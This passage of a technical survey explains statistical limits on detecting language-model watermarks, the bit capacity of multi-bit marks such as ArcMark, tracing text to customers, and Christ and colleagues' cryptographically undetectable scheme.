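Practical detectors add up evidence over tokens. Let Δ be the average KL divergence per token, in nats, between marked and unmarked text for someone who has the key. A text of n tokens supplies nΔ in total. The inequality that limits the warden in steganography also limits the key holder. If the false positive rate is α and the miss rate is β, then

(1 − β) ln((1 − β)/α) + β ln(β/(1 − α)) ≤ nΔ

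For a false-positive rate (α) of one in a million and a miss rate (β) of 10 per cent, the text must have at least 12.1/Δ tokens, where Δ is the divergence per token between marked and unmarked text. Halving Δ doubles this minimum. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) says that detection requires some divergence, because even the best test approaches guessing as the divergence approaches zero.

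If a green-list mark raises the share of green tokens from 50 to 60 per cent, Δ is about 0.02 and the minimum is about 600 tokens. If the mark raises the share only to 55 per cent, Δ falls to about a quarter of that value and the minimum rises to about 2,400 tokens. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximate formula for the detection rate of a detector that only counts green tokens. If the colours of successive tokens are independent, the formula implies that this detector needs about 900 tokens to detect the 60 per cent mark at the same error rates.

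Kirchenbauer and colleagues' formula assumes that the green list holds about half the model's probability at every step. For a boost of δ = 2, it predicts that 88 per cent of tokens will be green. In their test with OPT-1.3B, the average at that setting was about 80 per cent, because the boost has little effect when one token is already very likely. The formula can therefore underestimate how much text is needed to detect a real model's watermark.

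Aaronson's scheme leaves the token probabilities unchanged when averaged over keys, but Δ is not zero, because the text depends strongly on the key. When the key fully determines the token, a token of probability p supplies ln(1/p) nats of evidence. The average of ln(1/p) is the entropy, so Δ equals the entropy per token. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) proves that this amount does not depend on the watermarking scheme. It also finds that the standard optimal tests depend on the next-token probabilities, which the detector doesn't know. A detector that uses only the keyed number of each chosen token, as Aaronson's does, loses some of the evidence.

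The loss is substantial. The table shows how many tokens a detector needs to catch 90 per cent of marked texts at a false positive rate of one in a million, when every token offers the same two choices. The third column follows from He and colleagues' bound, and the fourth uses a bell-curve approximation for marked text.

| Odds of two tokens | Entropy per token (bits) | Fewest tokens for any scheme that preserves the odds | Tokens for Aaronson's summed score |
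|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.00 | 20 | about 180 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.88 | 26 | about 225 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.08 | about 430 | about 16,500 |

In the last row, nearly all the evidence comes from the rare token. Each appearance supplies ln(100), or 4.6 nats, while each appearance of the common token supplies 0.01. Reducing the chance of an accidental match to one in a million takes roughly 13.8 nats. In a text of 430 tokens, the common token contributes about 4 nats, so the text needs at least two rare tokens to come close. Texts of this length contain about four on average, but 7 per cent contain one or none.

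Aaronson's detector does poorly on such text because it adds a noisy score for every token. The mark raises the average score per token by only 0.05, against a standard deviation of about 1. Over 430 tokens the total excess is about 21, which is about one standard deviation of the total score for unmarked text of that length.

Huang and colleagues proved how these numbers grow as text becomes more predictable. If tokens are independent and each has a small entropy h, in nats, the number of tokens needed is proportional to

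(ln(1/h)/h) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/β))

apart from a factor that depends on the size of the vocabulary. Earlier schemes had guarantees that grew as 1/h². *Multi-Bit Distortion-Free Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2024) gives this rate for Aaronson's rule, multiplied by the logarithm of the inverse error rate. The formula has ln(1/h) in it because low entropy usually means rare surprises. If a token of probability q supplies most of the entropy, h is about q ln(1/q), and the first surprise takes about 1/q tokens to arrive.

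The amount of text needed stays proportional to 1/h even when the detector doesn't know the model, as long as the scheme can work on whole responses. The increase to 1/h² under some rules is therefore a shortcoming of those rules.

Huang and colleagues also compared schemes on Llama-2-7B-chat, using the MarkMyWords benchmark and a much looser false positive rate of 2 per cent. At temperature 1, their scheme needed 15 tokens on average to detect the mark, Aaronson's 93, Kirchenbauer's 136 and Christ and colleagues' 386. At temperature 0.3, where the model is more predictable, Huang's scheme needed about 60 tokens and Aaronson's 890. Kirchenbauer's scheme changes the model's probabilities, so it needed only 63 tokens at temperature 0.3 and still worked at temperature 0, with 65. Schemes that preserve the probabilities had no randomness to use at temperature 0.

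In this comparison, Huang and colleagues' detector had access to the model, which the other four did not need. They present the results as a measure of the remaining gap, not as a case for deploying their scheme.

### Better scores for predictable text

Part of the gap can be closed by scoring the same marked text differently. Li and colleagues looked for the best way to score r, the keyed number of the chosen token, in Aaronson's scheme. They assume only that no token has more than a stated probability. Their criterion is how fast the miss rate is guaranteed to fall as the text gets longer, for the least favourable distribution that meets this assumption. That distribution puts as much probability as it can on as few tokens as possible. If the ceiling is 99 per cent, it is 0.99 and 0.01, and the best score is

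ln(r^(1/99) + r^99)

This score stays close to zero for ordinary values of r and rises only when r is very near 1. It is −0.007 at r = 0.5 and 0.65 at r = 0.999, and it never exceeds 0.69. Aaronson's score, ln(1/(1 − r)), is already 0.69 at r = 0.5 and reaches 6.9 at r = 0.999. The better rule therefore gives almost no weight to most of the tokens that would only add noise.

Li and colleagues also compared Aaronson's score with a simpler one, ln r. Aaronson's is more efficient when the ceiling on token probabilities is between about 82 and 99.9 per cent, and ln r is more efficient when the ceiling is lower. They recorded 4,997 next-token distributions from ChatGPT-3.5-turbo on twenty prompts. In 57 per cent of them, the likeliest token had a probability above 82 per cent, which favours Aaronson's score. In about 19 per cent, it was at least 99.9 per cent, so these tokens carried almost no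 evidence under any score.

Lattimore uses a different test for the same scheme, modelled on the Anderson–Darling test, a classical method for checking whether numbers follow a given distribution. It is meant to bring the detection time close to the best possible for the particular text, whereas a rule like Li and colleagues' is designed for the worst case.

In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) redesigned the mark as well as the score. They found that in routine tasks with Llama and Mistral models, the most likely token usually had a probability of at least one half. So they looked for scores that separate marked from unmarked text as much as possible at these probabilities, while preserving each token's probability.

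The method starts with a table that assigns a score to every combination of a token and a keyed value. For each next token, the encoder looks for the joint distribution of tokens and keyed values that gives the highest average score without changing the distribution of either one on its own. This is an optimal transport problem, and the encoder solves it approximately with a standard algorithm. The detector looks up the scores in the table and averages them, so it doesn't need the model.

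SimplexWater scores each token 0 or 1 for each keyed value, so every token has a string of zeros and ones. If two tokens had the same string, choosing between them would never change the score and so would not help the detector. Tsur and colleagues therefore take the strings from a simplex code, an error-correcting code in which any two strings differ in about half their positions. When the model chooses between two equally likely tokens from a large vocabulary, the watermark raises the average score by about 0.25 even for the worst pair, and no other set of binary strings can guarantee more.

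HeavyWater lets scores vary continuously. Suppose one token has a probability of 99 per cent and another has 1 per cent. The encoder chooses the rare token only for the 1 per cent of keyed values at which its score exceeds the common token's by the most. This raises the average score by one hundredth of the average difference among those values. Heavy-tailed distributions occasionally produce very large scores, which makes this difference larger relative to the usual variation. Aaronson's scheme is the case in which scores come from the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is lighter. HeavyWater uses a lognormal distribution, which worked best in practice, although a gamma distribution did best in the theoretical analysis.

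Tsur and colleagues tested their two new schemes on financial questions and code completion, using Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. On the questions with Llama-2-7B, the new schemes needed the fewest tokens to reach a false positive rate of one in 1,000. On code, replacing the green-list rule while keeping the same hashing improved the logarithm of the p-value by up to 250 per cent. The p-value is the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high. Tsur and colleagues acknowledge that averaging scores may not be the best test. Their theory also assumes a fresh random keyed value for every token, which hashing earlier tokens does not guarantee.

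*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) studies a scheme that limits the key's influence on the text. For long texts in which the mark is sparse and the signal fades as the text grows, it proves a sharp boundary beyond which no test has useful power. As with the square-root law, a total signal that grows more slowly than √n cannot be distinguished from the random variation of the scores.

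### Why the limit on keyless detectors does not apply

A well-known impossibility result seems to rule out all of this. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, consider a detector that gives each text a number and must separate a model's texts from people's. They measure success by the AUROC, which is the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If V is the total variation distance between machine and human text, then

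AUROC ≤ 1/2 + V − V²/2

When the total variation distance V between human and machine text is 0.2, even the best detector can reach an AUROC of only 0.68. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that V will shrink as models get better at imitating people, so detection will become less reliable.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues in response that V depends on how much text the detector sees. If machine and human writing differ at all, V approaches 1 as the detector sees more independent samples from the same source. More text doesn't help if the two distributions are identical, because V stays at zero.

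A keyed detector can succeed even then, because it examines the text together with the keyed numbers. Suppose people and a model both write strings of 20 tokens, and each token is equally likely to be A or B. Their texts have the same distribution, so V is zero and no keyless detector can do better than guessing. If the key determines the model's 20 choices, the model's text always matches the key, while a person's text matches it about one time in a million. The total variation distance between the distributions of text paired with keyed numbers is then 1 − 2⁻²⁰, and the same formula allows an AUROC of almost exactly 1.

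## How many bits a hidden message can carry

A zero-bit watermark only identifies a text as a model's output. An operator may also want to know which customer asked for the text, which version of the model wrote it, or when. Twenty bits are enough to give each of a million customers a unique number, and every eight bits added multiply the number of possible messages by 256.

Capacity is the largest number of message bits per token that a decoder can recover with an error probability that shrinks to zero as the text gets longer. Claude Shannon introduced the idea in 1948 for noisy communication lines. If a line flips one bit in ten at random, the flips have an entropy of 0.47 bits per transmitted bit, and the capacity is the remaining 0.53 bits. A sender can get as close to this rate as they like by spreading the message over a long enough codeword, but no code can reliably exceed it.

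### From given pictures to sampled text

In 1980, Sergei Gel'fand and Mark Pinsker worked out the capacity of a channel whose condition the sender knows and the receiver doesn't. For example, half the cells in a damaged memory chip might be stuck at 0 or 1, with only the writer knowing which. In a group of three cells with the middle one stuck at 1, the message could be 0 if the cells add up to an even number and 1 if the sum is odd. To store a 0, the writer sets the cells to 1, 1 and 0. The reader adds them up, gets 2 and reads a 0 without knowing which cell is stuck.

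With 1,000 cells, writer and reader can agree on several hundred such sums over random groups of cells. The writer can almost always satisfy nearly as many sums as there are free cells, so the chip stores almost 500 bits, about as many as if the reader had known the stuck cells too. Gel'fand and Pinsker's general formula for the capacity is

max [I(U;X) − I(U;S)]

Here S is the channel's condition, X is what the receiver sees and U is the pattern the sender aims for. The first term is the information that X gives about the pattern. The second is the part of the pattern that the sender had to use to match the channel's condition. The formula assumes that the sender knows the condition of the whole channel before starting. In 1958, Shannon studied the harder case, in which the sender learns the condition one step at a time.

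Pierre Moulin and Joseph O'Sullivan applied this theory to messages hidden in pictures and recordings. In their model, the sender may change a given picture by a limited amount, and an attacker may then change it by a limited amount too. The capacity is the rate the sender can guarantee against the attacker's best strategy.

A language model's text doesn't exist until the software samples it, so there is no original to damage. The limit is instead on how far watermarking may shift the distribution of texts. In *Distributional Information Embedding*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare the older problem of hiding a message in a given text to writing on dirty paper, where existing marks interfere with the message. A watermarking encoder generates the text itself, so it can let the message determine the random choices that would otherwise interfere with it.

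How much of that randomness a message can use depends on what the encoder and the decoder know. *ARCMARK* (Gilani, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) introduced an artificial source that makes these cases easy to compare. At every position, the model is offered two words picked at random from a large vocabulary, say "harbour" and "seventeen", and chooses between them with equal odds, so each token has exactly one bit of entropy. Guo and colleagues used the same source in their calculation.

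### One bit per token if the decoder knows the odds

Suppose the decoder knows which two words the model could choose between at each position. The encoder flips each message bit if the matching secret key bit is 1, then writes the alphabetically earlier word for a 0 and the later word for a 1. The decoder reads the bit from the word and undoes the flip. Each token carries one full bit, and because the key bits are random, each word still appears half the time.

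A scheme that preserves the model's token probabilities can't carry more bits than the text's entropy, because the keyed numbers are independent of the message and every bit of it has to come from the text. He and colleagues prove that the capacity equals the entropy per token when tokens are drawn independently from one distribution, both sides share the keyed numbers, and the length goes to infinity. They also say that the result extends to sources whose statistics stay constant over time and can be estimated from any single long text. The decoder in their proof needs to know the model's distribution.

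A text of limited length also has to keep false positives rare. If the decoder read every 200-token text as some 200-bit message, it would find a message in everything people write. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes*, derive the lowest possible chance of error for m equally likely messages, where an error is either a missed mark or a wrong message. If the mark leaves the model's distribution Q unchanged and the text alone reveals nothing about the message, this minimum is

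Σ max(Q(x) − α/m, 0)

The formula is the minimum miss rate for zero-bit detection with α/m in place of α, because the permitted false positives must be divided among the m messages.

If a prompt has a million equally likely answers and the false positive rate is one in a million, a zero-bit mark can, in principle, catch every marked answer. With a one-byte message, the minimum error rises to 1 − 1/256, or 99.6 per cent, and it returns to zero only when there are 256 million answers. Each message bit requires one bit of entropy beyond what detection needs. In the source with two words per position, 200 tokens have 200 bits of entropy. Detection at this false positive rate uses about 20 of them, which leaves 180 for the message.

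An operator who accepts some change to the token probabilities can embed more bits. The capacity is then the highest entropy of any distribution within the permitted KL divergence of the original, which is reached by flattening the distribution, as a higher temperature does. Moving a 70/30 choice to 60/40 adds 0.09 bits of capacity for a divergence of 0.023 nats. In their work on watermark forensics, Li and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the operator writes the customer's number into the first few tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary, two tokens would be enough for a million customers, but anyone could see the number.

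### What an encoder gains by looking ahead

A decoder often has only the finished text and the key. For the two-word source, it can't determine which other word the model could have written. Guo and colleagues ask how much an encoder can still convey if it has the distributions for a block of upcoming tokens.

Their answer treats the text like the damaged chip. Encoder and decoder divide the vocabulary into two equal groups, 0 and 1. About half the time, the two words on offer come from different groups and the encoder can choose either value. Otherwise both come from the same group and the position is stuck. The encoder can see the stuck positions in advance, so it can choose the free ones to make the agreed sums come out right. For a vocabulary of V words, the rate is the probability that the two words come from different groups:

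R = ⌊V²/4⌋ / (V(V − 1)/2)

The brackets mean rounding down. As V grows, the rate approaches 0.5 bits per token.

Guo and colleagues prove that this is the best rate when the pattern U has two values, but their general formula allows higher rates with more values. With k equal groups, the rate is 1 − 1/k, the probability that two random words come from different groups, so four groups give 0.75. If every word forms its own group, U is the token itself and the formula gives the token's full entropy, one bit.

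An encoder with access to the next n pairs of words can choose among 2ⁿ texts. If the decoder reads the message by hashing the whole text to slightly fewer than n bits, at least one of those texts will almost certainly produce the right message. The missing half bit therefore results from using only two groups. An encoder with access to enough upcoming pairs can fully compensate for a decoder that lacks them, although searching through 2ⁿ texts is impractical for long blocks.

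An ordinary language model also can't easily provide foresight, because each distribution depends on the tokens before it. Diffusion language models are better suited because they start with a block of masked positions and predict several of them at once. Guo and colleagues tested one, LLaDA-8B, on 50 news prompts, using two blocks of eight tokens and keeping only the 20 most probable sequences for each block. With polar codes, an efficient family of error-correcting codes, they embedded 0.375 bits per token in text with an average entropy of 0.5 bits per token. Fewer than 10 per cent of the message bits were wrong after decoding.

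That is a high share of the available entropy, but the decoder needed the statistics of each block, including which sequences were possible under each set of distributions. The optimisation also becomes exponentially harder as blocks get longer. If each block carried three message bits and a tenth of the bits were wrong, roughly one block in four would contain an error.

### Choosing one token at a time

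An ordinary model's encoder sees only the next distribution. Gilani and colleagues derive the capacity for this case, in which the decoder never learns the distributions. They assume that the distributions themselves vary independently from token to token, and that each token keeps its original probability on average over keys, whatever the message. The capacity is then

max I(W;X), subject to Pr(X = x | Q = q) = q(x)

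W stands for everything the encoder brings to the choice, including the message and the key. Q is the distribution it happens to face, and X is the token it writes. For the two-word source with N words in the vocabulary, the formula becomes

log₂N + Σ pₜ log₂pₜ, where pₜ = t / (N(N − 1)/2)

The sum runs from t = 1 to N − 1. As N grows, the capacity falls to 1 − 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.279 bits per token.

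A simple scheme reaches this limit and shows how information is lost. The encoder numbers all the words in the vocabulary and masks the message with key bits as before. It then writes the lower-numbered of the two words for a 0 and the higher-numbered for a 1. The decoder sees the chosen word but not the other one. If the chosen word is a tenth of the way down the list, 90 per cent of the possible alternatives have higher numbers, so the bit was 0 with a probability of 90 per cent. The word then gives 0.53 bits of information, the same as a line that flips one bit in ten. A word from the middle of the list gives none. On average, the decoder is left with 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.721, bits of uncertainty about each bit.

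The capacity depends on the size of the vocabulary, which determines how much the decoder can infer about the rival word. With two words, the decoder can identify the rival with certainty, and the capacity is one bit. With three, the capacity falls to two thirds of a bit.

With the same source, an encoder can also send more if it sees the whole block in advance. Suppose an encoder uses the two fixed groups but sees only one pair at a time. In half the positions it can choose a word from the group it wants, and in the other half it gets that group by luck half the time. The decoder therefore reads the intended value with a probability of 75 per cent, which gives only 0.19 bits per token. An encoder that uses the same two groups but sees the whole block gets 0.5 bits per token.

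| What the encoder sees | What the decoder knows besides the key | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| The next pair of words | Every pair | 1 |
| The whole block of pairs | Two fixed groups of words | 0.5 |
| The whole block of pairs | A finer grouping, or a hash of the text | Up to 1 |
| The next pair of words | The numbering of the words | 0.279 |

In real text, a model doesn't choose between two random words. A decoder can often guess the alternatives from the surrounding sentence, and a smaller language model could help. Gilani and colleagues say that calculating their capacity for more realistic distributions is still a challenge, so 0.279 is not a limit for English prose.

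All of these rates assume that the odds need to stay unchanged only on average over keys. Kim and colleagues prove that if a scheme must also limit how far the odds deviate under each key, the capacity falls steeply towards zero as that limit shrinks. For example, if each key may shift a 50/50 choice between two words to 55/45 at most, a token carries only 0.007 bits, even when the decoder knows both words. A two-byte message would then need at least 2,200 tokens.

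### ArcMark

Gilani and colleagues also built a practical scheme, ArcMark, for a decoder that has the key but not the model. Many earlier schemes assign one message bit to each token. ArcMark makes every token depend on the whole message, so the decoder can combine evidence from all the tokens.

At each position, a hash of the secret key and the three preceding tokens supplies random numbers. The encoder uses some of them to turn the message into a single symbol. For example, with the message 101 and eight possible symbols, the random numbers for the three bits might be 3, 6 and 7. The encoder adds the numbers for the bits that are 1, 3 + 7 = 10, and takes the remainder after dividing by eight, so the symbol is 2. This method is a random linear code, a standard way to spread a message over many symbols.

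The encoder then places the symbol on a circle. Symbol 2 out of 8 lies a quarter of the way round, at 90 degrees. The key adds a random shift, say 90 degrees, so the target is at 180. The key also arranges the vocabulary around the same circle in random order. If "harbour" at 150 degrees and "seventeen" at 300 are equally likely under the model, the encoder writes "harbour" because it is closer to the target.

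Always choosing the closest token would make every token equally likely, even when the model gives them unequal probabilities. To avoid this, ArcMark solves an optimal transport problem, as SimplexWater does. It matches possible targets to tokens so that the average distance between them on the circle is as small as possible while each token keeps its probability. For example, with 64 possible shifts and two tokens with probabilities of 70% and 30%, the likelier token receives 44 shifts, the other receives 19, and they split the last one four to one in favor of the likelier token. Each token receives the shifts nearest to it, as far as these quotas allow.

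To decode, the software finds "harbour" at 150 degrees, subtracts the shift and gets 60. The true message, 101, corresponds to 90 degrees, so it is off by 30. The wrong message 110 corresponds to 45 degrees, so it fits this token better. Chance errors like this average out over many tokens. When two words are equally likely, the true message is off by 60 degrees on average and a wrong one by 90. When one word has all the probability, both are off by 90 degrees on average, so the token carries no information about the message.

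Gilani and colleagues prove that a version of ArcMark with a slightly different score reaches the capacity of 0.279 bits for the two-word source. They tested the simpler version on news prompts with Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, using messages of one to four bytes and texts of up to 300 tokens. Their main measure was message accuracy, the share of texts from which the decoder recovered every bit. They compared ArcMark mainly with BiMark, which also aims to preserve the token odds but encodes one bit per token. ArcMark was more accurate, and its lead grew with message length.

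In a further test, each sentence had a 30 per cent chance of being translated into French and back. The table gives message accuracy, in per cent, for two-byte messages with and without this translation.

| Model and length | ArcMark | BiMark | ArcMark, translated | BiMark, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, 50 tokens | 59.8 | 15.3 | 25.7 | 7.5 |
| Llama3-8B, 100 tokens | 90.3 | 53.0 | 50.7 | 25.5 |
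| Llama3-8B, 300 tokens | 97.6 | 94.2 | 90.4 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, 50 tokens | 46.6 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, 100 tokens | 80.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, 300 tokens | 93.7 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 61.8 |

On all three models, ArcMark recovered more three-byte messages from these partly translated texts than BiMark did from untouched ones. However, the attack was mild because it left about 70 per cent of the sentences unchanged.

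Two bytes in 300 tokens is 0.05 bits per token. Unmarked Llama text of that length had a perplexity of 5.4, which corresponds to roughly 2.4 bits of entropy per token, or about 700 bits in total. A decoder with access to the model could in principle use nearly all of that, while the two-byte test used about 2 per cent. The tests may stop at four bytes partly because of the computation that decoding requires. ArcMark compares the text with every possible message, so the work grows as 2ᵇ for b message bits, as Kim and colleagues point out. Two bytes require 65,536 comparisons and four bytes require 4.3 billion, whereas BiMark's decoding work grows only in proportion to message length.

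Perplexity differed slightly from the original model's. On Llama, 300-token texts had a perplexity of 5.16 with a two-byte message and 5.09 with a four-byte message, compared with 5.37 without a watermark. The standard errors were 0.06 to 0.09. At 50 tokens, there was almost no difference for either message length. A likely cause of the lower perplexity is the repetition that keyed numbers can produce when the same three tokens recur, so it doesn't necessarily mean better text. BiMark's perplexity was 5.77, higher than the unmarked model's.

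ArcMark's scores on question answering and code completion stayed close to the unmarked model's. In a programming test, the share of problems solved within five attempts fell from 75 to 70 per cent for Llama and rose from 79 to 80 per cent for Qwen. The standard errors were about three points, so neither change is clear evidence of harm or benefit.

### Naming one customer among many

To trace a text to a customer, an operator can give each customer a separate key. Li and colleagues calculate how much text is then needed to name the right one out of N. If h is the entropy per token, the answer is about

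log(N/δ) / h

where δ is now the accepted risk of accusing any innocent customer. For a million customers and a risk of 1 in 1,000, N/δ is a billion, or 30 bits. Text with one bit of entropy per token therefore needs 30 tokens.

The law assumes that nobody has edited the text and that the decoder knows the model's probabilities and every customer's key. The decoder can then rerun the model with each key, much as Huang and colleagues' detector does, and check whether the output matches the text exactly. An innocent customer's key produces a match with probability p(x), the text's probability under the model. If the decoder accuses someone only if p(x) is below δ/N, the chance of accusing each innocent customer is less than δ/N, and the chance of accusing any of them is less than δ.

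This guarantee holds for any model and any length, but some texts take longer than others to become improbable enough to pass the threshold. In the two-word source, any given 30-token text has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, just under one in a billion. If the two words instead had probabilities of 99% and 1% at every token, a text would need about 370 tokens on average to become that improbable. A stock refusal that the model gives half the time never passes the threshold.

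Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better when there are many customers. Identifying one of a million customers takes 20 bits, and a text can't carry more bits than its entropy. The other ten bits are needed for the 1-in-1,000 guarantee. The same calculation applies to any message, so adding a two-byte date to the customer's number would take 16 more tokens at one bit each.

A more obvious rule is to wait until accidental fits are rare, then accuse any customer whose key fits the text. This takes more tokens than a rule that accuses no one over a predictable text, because predictable texts cause most of the accidental fits. The expected number of innocent keys that fit is (N − 1)e^(−nr), where N is the number of customers, n is the number of tokens, and r = −ln Σ pᵢ² measures how rarely two independent draws agree. For a source with odds of 90/10 and 4.3 billion customers,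 the obvious rule needs about 112 tokens. The law's leading term gives 68, with about nine more for a 5 per cent risk of a false accusation.

Li and colleagues measured both quantities on three small models, GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. The obvious rule needed between 1.57 and 1.61 times as much text. GPT-2's output, marked with Aaronson's rule, had an entropy of 5.5 bits per token, so a typical text would pass the 30-bit threshold after six tokens. But a single changed word can break the exact match, and it is an open question how much text a decoder needs if it must tolerate edits. Even unedited text has to be longer when the model's probabilities are unavailable. At 0.279 bits per token, the 20 bits of a customer's number alone take at least 72 tokens.

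### Text that is detectable but anonymous

Detection takes fewer bits than identification, so over a range of text lengths an operator can tell that its model wrote a text but not for which customer. Suppose the operator uses the first ten bits of entropy for a signal that all customers share, and the next 20 for the customer's number. In the two-word source, a decoder that knows the model can detect the mark after ten tokens with a false positive rate of about 1 in 1,000, but it can't reliably identify the customer until it has 30. With N customers and h bits of entropy per token, the range is log₂N/h tokens wide, or 20 tokens here. Doubling the number of customers adds one token in this source.

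For marks that change the odds, the range can be much wider. If the mark adds a KL divergence of at most Δ nats per token, Li and colleagues show that any method of naming one of N customers from n tokens errs with a probability of at least

1 − (nΔ + ln 2) / ln N

For the green-list mark with 60 per cent green tokens, Δ is about 0.02. With a million customers and 300 tokens, the operator would identify the wrong customer at least half the time, and identifying the right one reliably would take at least 690 tokens. The amount of text needed to detect a mark doesn't grow with the number of customers, as long as their marks share some feature.

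Li and colleagues simulated a watermark meant to show which of 4,096 customers a text came from. Of two possible tokens, the mark always favoured the same one, but each customer's key applied the bias at different positions. An excess of the favoured token revealed the mark, and the token's positions identified the customer. At 1,400 tokens, the detector caught 99 per cent of marked texts, but the decoder identified the right customer only 28 per cent of the time. At 2,200 tokens, the decoder was right 55 per cent of the time.

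In a test on GPT-2, Kirchenbauer's green-list method marked a quarter of the vocabulary green and added 2 to the logits of green tokens. Under the right key, 62 per cent of the generated tokens were green, compared with 25 per cent under any other key. Detection was nearly certain by 28 tokens. The text length at which the decoder identified the right customer half the time rose from 16 tokens for 256 customers to 61 for 268 million, or about 2.3 tokens each time the number of customers doubled. At that rate, identifying one of a million customers half the time would take about 43 tokens.

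Naming one of 256 customers appears to take less text than detection because the two thresholds reflect different standards. An operator would be unlikely to accuse a customer on evidence that is wrong half the time, so in practice the range of text that can be detected but not traced to a customer extends further than these measurements suggest.

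## Schemes no efficient test can detect without the key

The capacity results above assume fresh keyed numbers for every token. A real scheme has to compute those numbers from a short key, and an observer who can make them repeat can detect the watermark. Christ and colleagues solved this problem by computing the numbers from both the key and a random stretch of the response itself, which keeps them fresh. Their scheme is undetectable in the strict sense defined earlier.

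### Turning tokens into bits

The scheme works on bits, so the operator first gives every token a distinct binary string. Seventeen bits per token are enough for GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens. The software then chooses a token's string one bit at a time, in a way that keeps every token's original probability. Suppose a model has four possible tokens, coded 00, 01, 10 and 11, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first bit is 0 with probability 0.7. If it is 0, the second bit is 0 with probability 0.4/0.7, or about 57 per cent.

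The software chooses each marked bit by the two-token rule from the first section, writing a 1 if the keyed number u is at most the probability of a 1. The detector scores each 1 as ln(1/u) and each 0 as ln(1/(1 − u)). As with Aaronson's score, the average is 1 in unmarked text. Marking raises the average by the bit's entropy in nats, so a marked bit with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 averages 1.61.

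### Taking the seed from the response

Each response needs its own keyed numbers, so the function that computes them needs a different input each time. The input could be a counter, but the operator would have to keep track of it across all responses, and the detector would have to try every value. It could also be a random label, but the detector would need the label, and printing it in the text would reveal the watermark.

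Christ and colleagues use the opening of the response as the label:

1. The software samples the first bits in the ordinary way and adds up their surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability each one had. An outcome with probability 0.7 adds 0.51 bits, and one with probability 0.3 adds 1.74.
2. When the total reaches λ, the length of the secret key in bits, the software stores everything written so far as the seed, r.
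3. From then on, the keyed number at position i is F(r, i), where F is a pseudorandom function that depends on the secret key.

With a 128-bit key and 2.4 bits of entropy per token, as in the Llama texts of the previous section, the seed takes about 53 tokens. If a prompt has only one possible answer, the total entropy never reaches λ and the answer stays unmarked. Many older steganography schemes could not make this check because their encoders could draw samples but had no access to the probabilities.

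The detector has no record of where the seed ends, so it tries every possible opening as the seed, recomputes the keyed numbers for the rest of the text and adds up the scores. For n bits of unmarked text, the total averages n with a standard deviation of √n. The detector flags the text if any opening gives a total above n + λ√n. With λ = 128, the false positive rate for a 1,000-token text is provably at most about 1 in 150 million, even though the detector tries 17,000 openings.

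This version fails if someone copies only the middle of a response. A second version therefore keeps renewing the seed. Once a marked stretch has enough surprisal for reliable detection, it becomes the seed for the next stretch. The detector has to try every possible start and end of the seed and every possible end of the marked stretch, so its running time grows at least as fast as the cube of the text's length.

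### Why the mark is invisible without the key

If F were a truly random function, it would act as a table with an independent random number for every possible input. The software would sample the seed normally. Unless an earlier response had the same seed, the rest of the response would use numbers from the table that no earlier response had used, so the response would follow the model's probabilities exactly.

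Every seed has at least λ bits of surprisal, so whatever prompt the observer sends, the response reproduces a particular earlier seed with probability at most 2^−λ. After t − 1 responses, the next one repeats one of their seeds with probability at most (t − 1)2^−λ. With λ = 128, the chance of any repeat among a trillion responses is below 1 in 600 trillion.

Suppose an efficient observer could recognise the mark when the software uses F. A tester could then run the watermarking software with numbers from a black box containing either F or the random table, and let the observer query the software. The observer would find the mark only if the box contained F, so its answers would distinguish F from a random function. No efficient test can do this if F is pseudorandom. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do, so the scheme needs no stronger assumption than the steganography of Hopper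 and colleagues.

### How much entropy the scheme needs

For a complete response of L bits, Christ and colleagues guarantee detection, except with negligible probability, if its surprisal is at least

(4 / ln 2) λ√L ≈ 5.8 λ√L

An excerpt of L bits needs twice as much. The factor √L appears because the score's random variation grows as √L, and the signal has to exceed it. In natural language, surprisal grows roughly in proportion to length, and Christ and colleagues confirmed this in the output of popular models. A long enough text therefore meets the condition, but doubling λ or halving the entropy per token quadruples the required length.

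The condition applies to the response the model actually wrote, because a model with high average entropy can still write a predictable response. In the earlier example of the stock refusal, the model has an entropy of 21 bits, but the refusal has a surprisal of only one bit, so it can't carry an undetectable mark.

Every undetectable scheme must limit its promise of detection to responses with enough surprisal. A response with ten bits of surprisal appears about once in 1,024 attempts, so an observer can measure its frequency accurately by repeating the prompt. To keep false positives rare, the detector may flag that response under only a tiny share of keys. To mark such common responses under any one key, the software would have to favour the few that the detector flags, and the observer would see their frequencies shift. Christ and colleagues prove that if a scheme marks a noticeable share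 of responses with up to t bits of surprisal, an observer can expose it with a number of queries exponential in t.

This argument requires t to be so large that nobody could make that many queries, but it gives no reason for t to grow with the length of the text. A simpler scheme by Christ and colleagues needs only 6λ bits at any length. The software regenerates the whole response until its keyed hash is b zeros. The false positive rate is 2^−b, but this takes about 2^b drafts, or about a million for b = 20. Christ and colleagues left open whether an efficient scheme with negligible false positives could avoid the factor √L.

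### How much text must stay intact

At 2.4 bits of surprisal per token and with a 128-bit key, the formula requires an excerpt of about 6.4 million tokens. It is this long mainly because λ sets both the seed length and the detection threshold, and a threshold of 128 standard deviations is far stricter than any operator needs.

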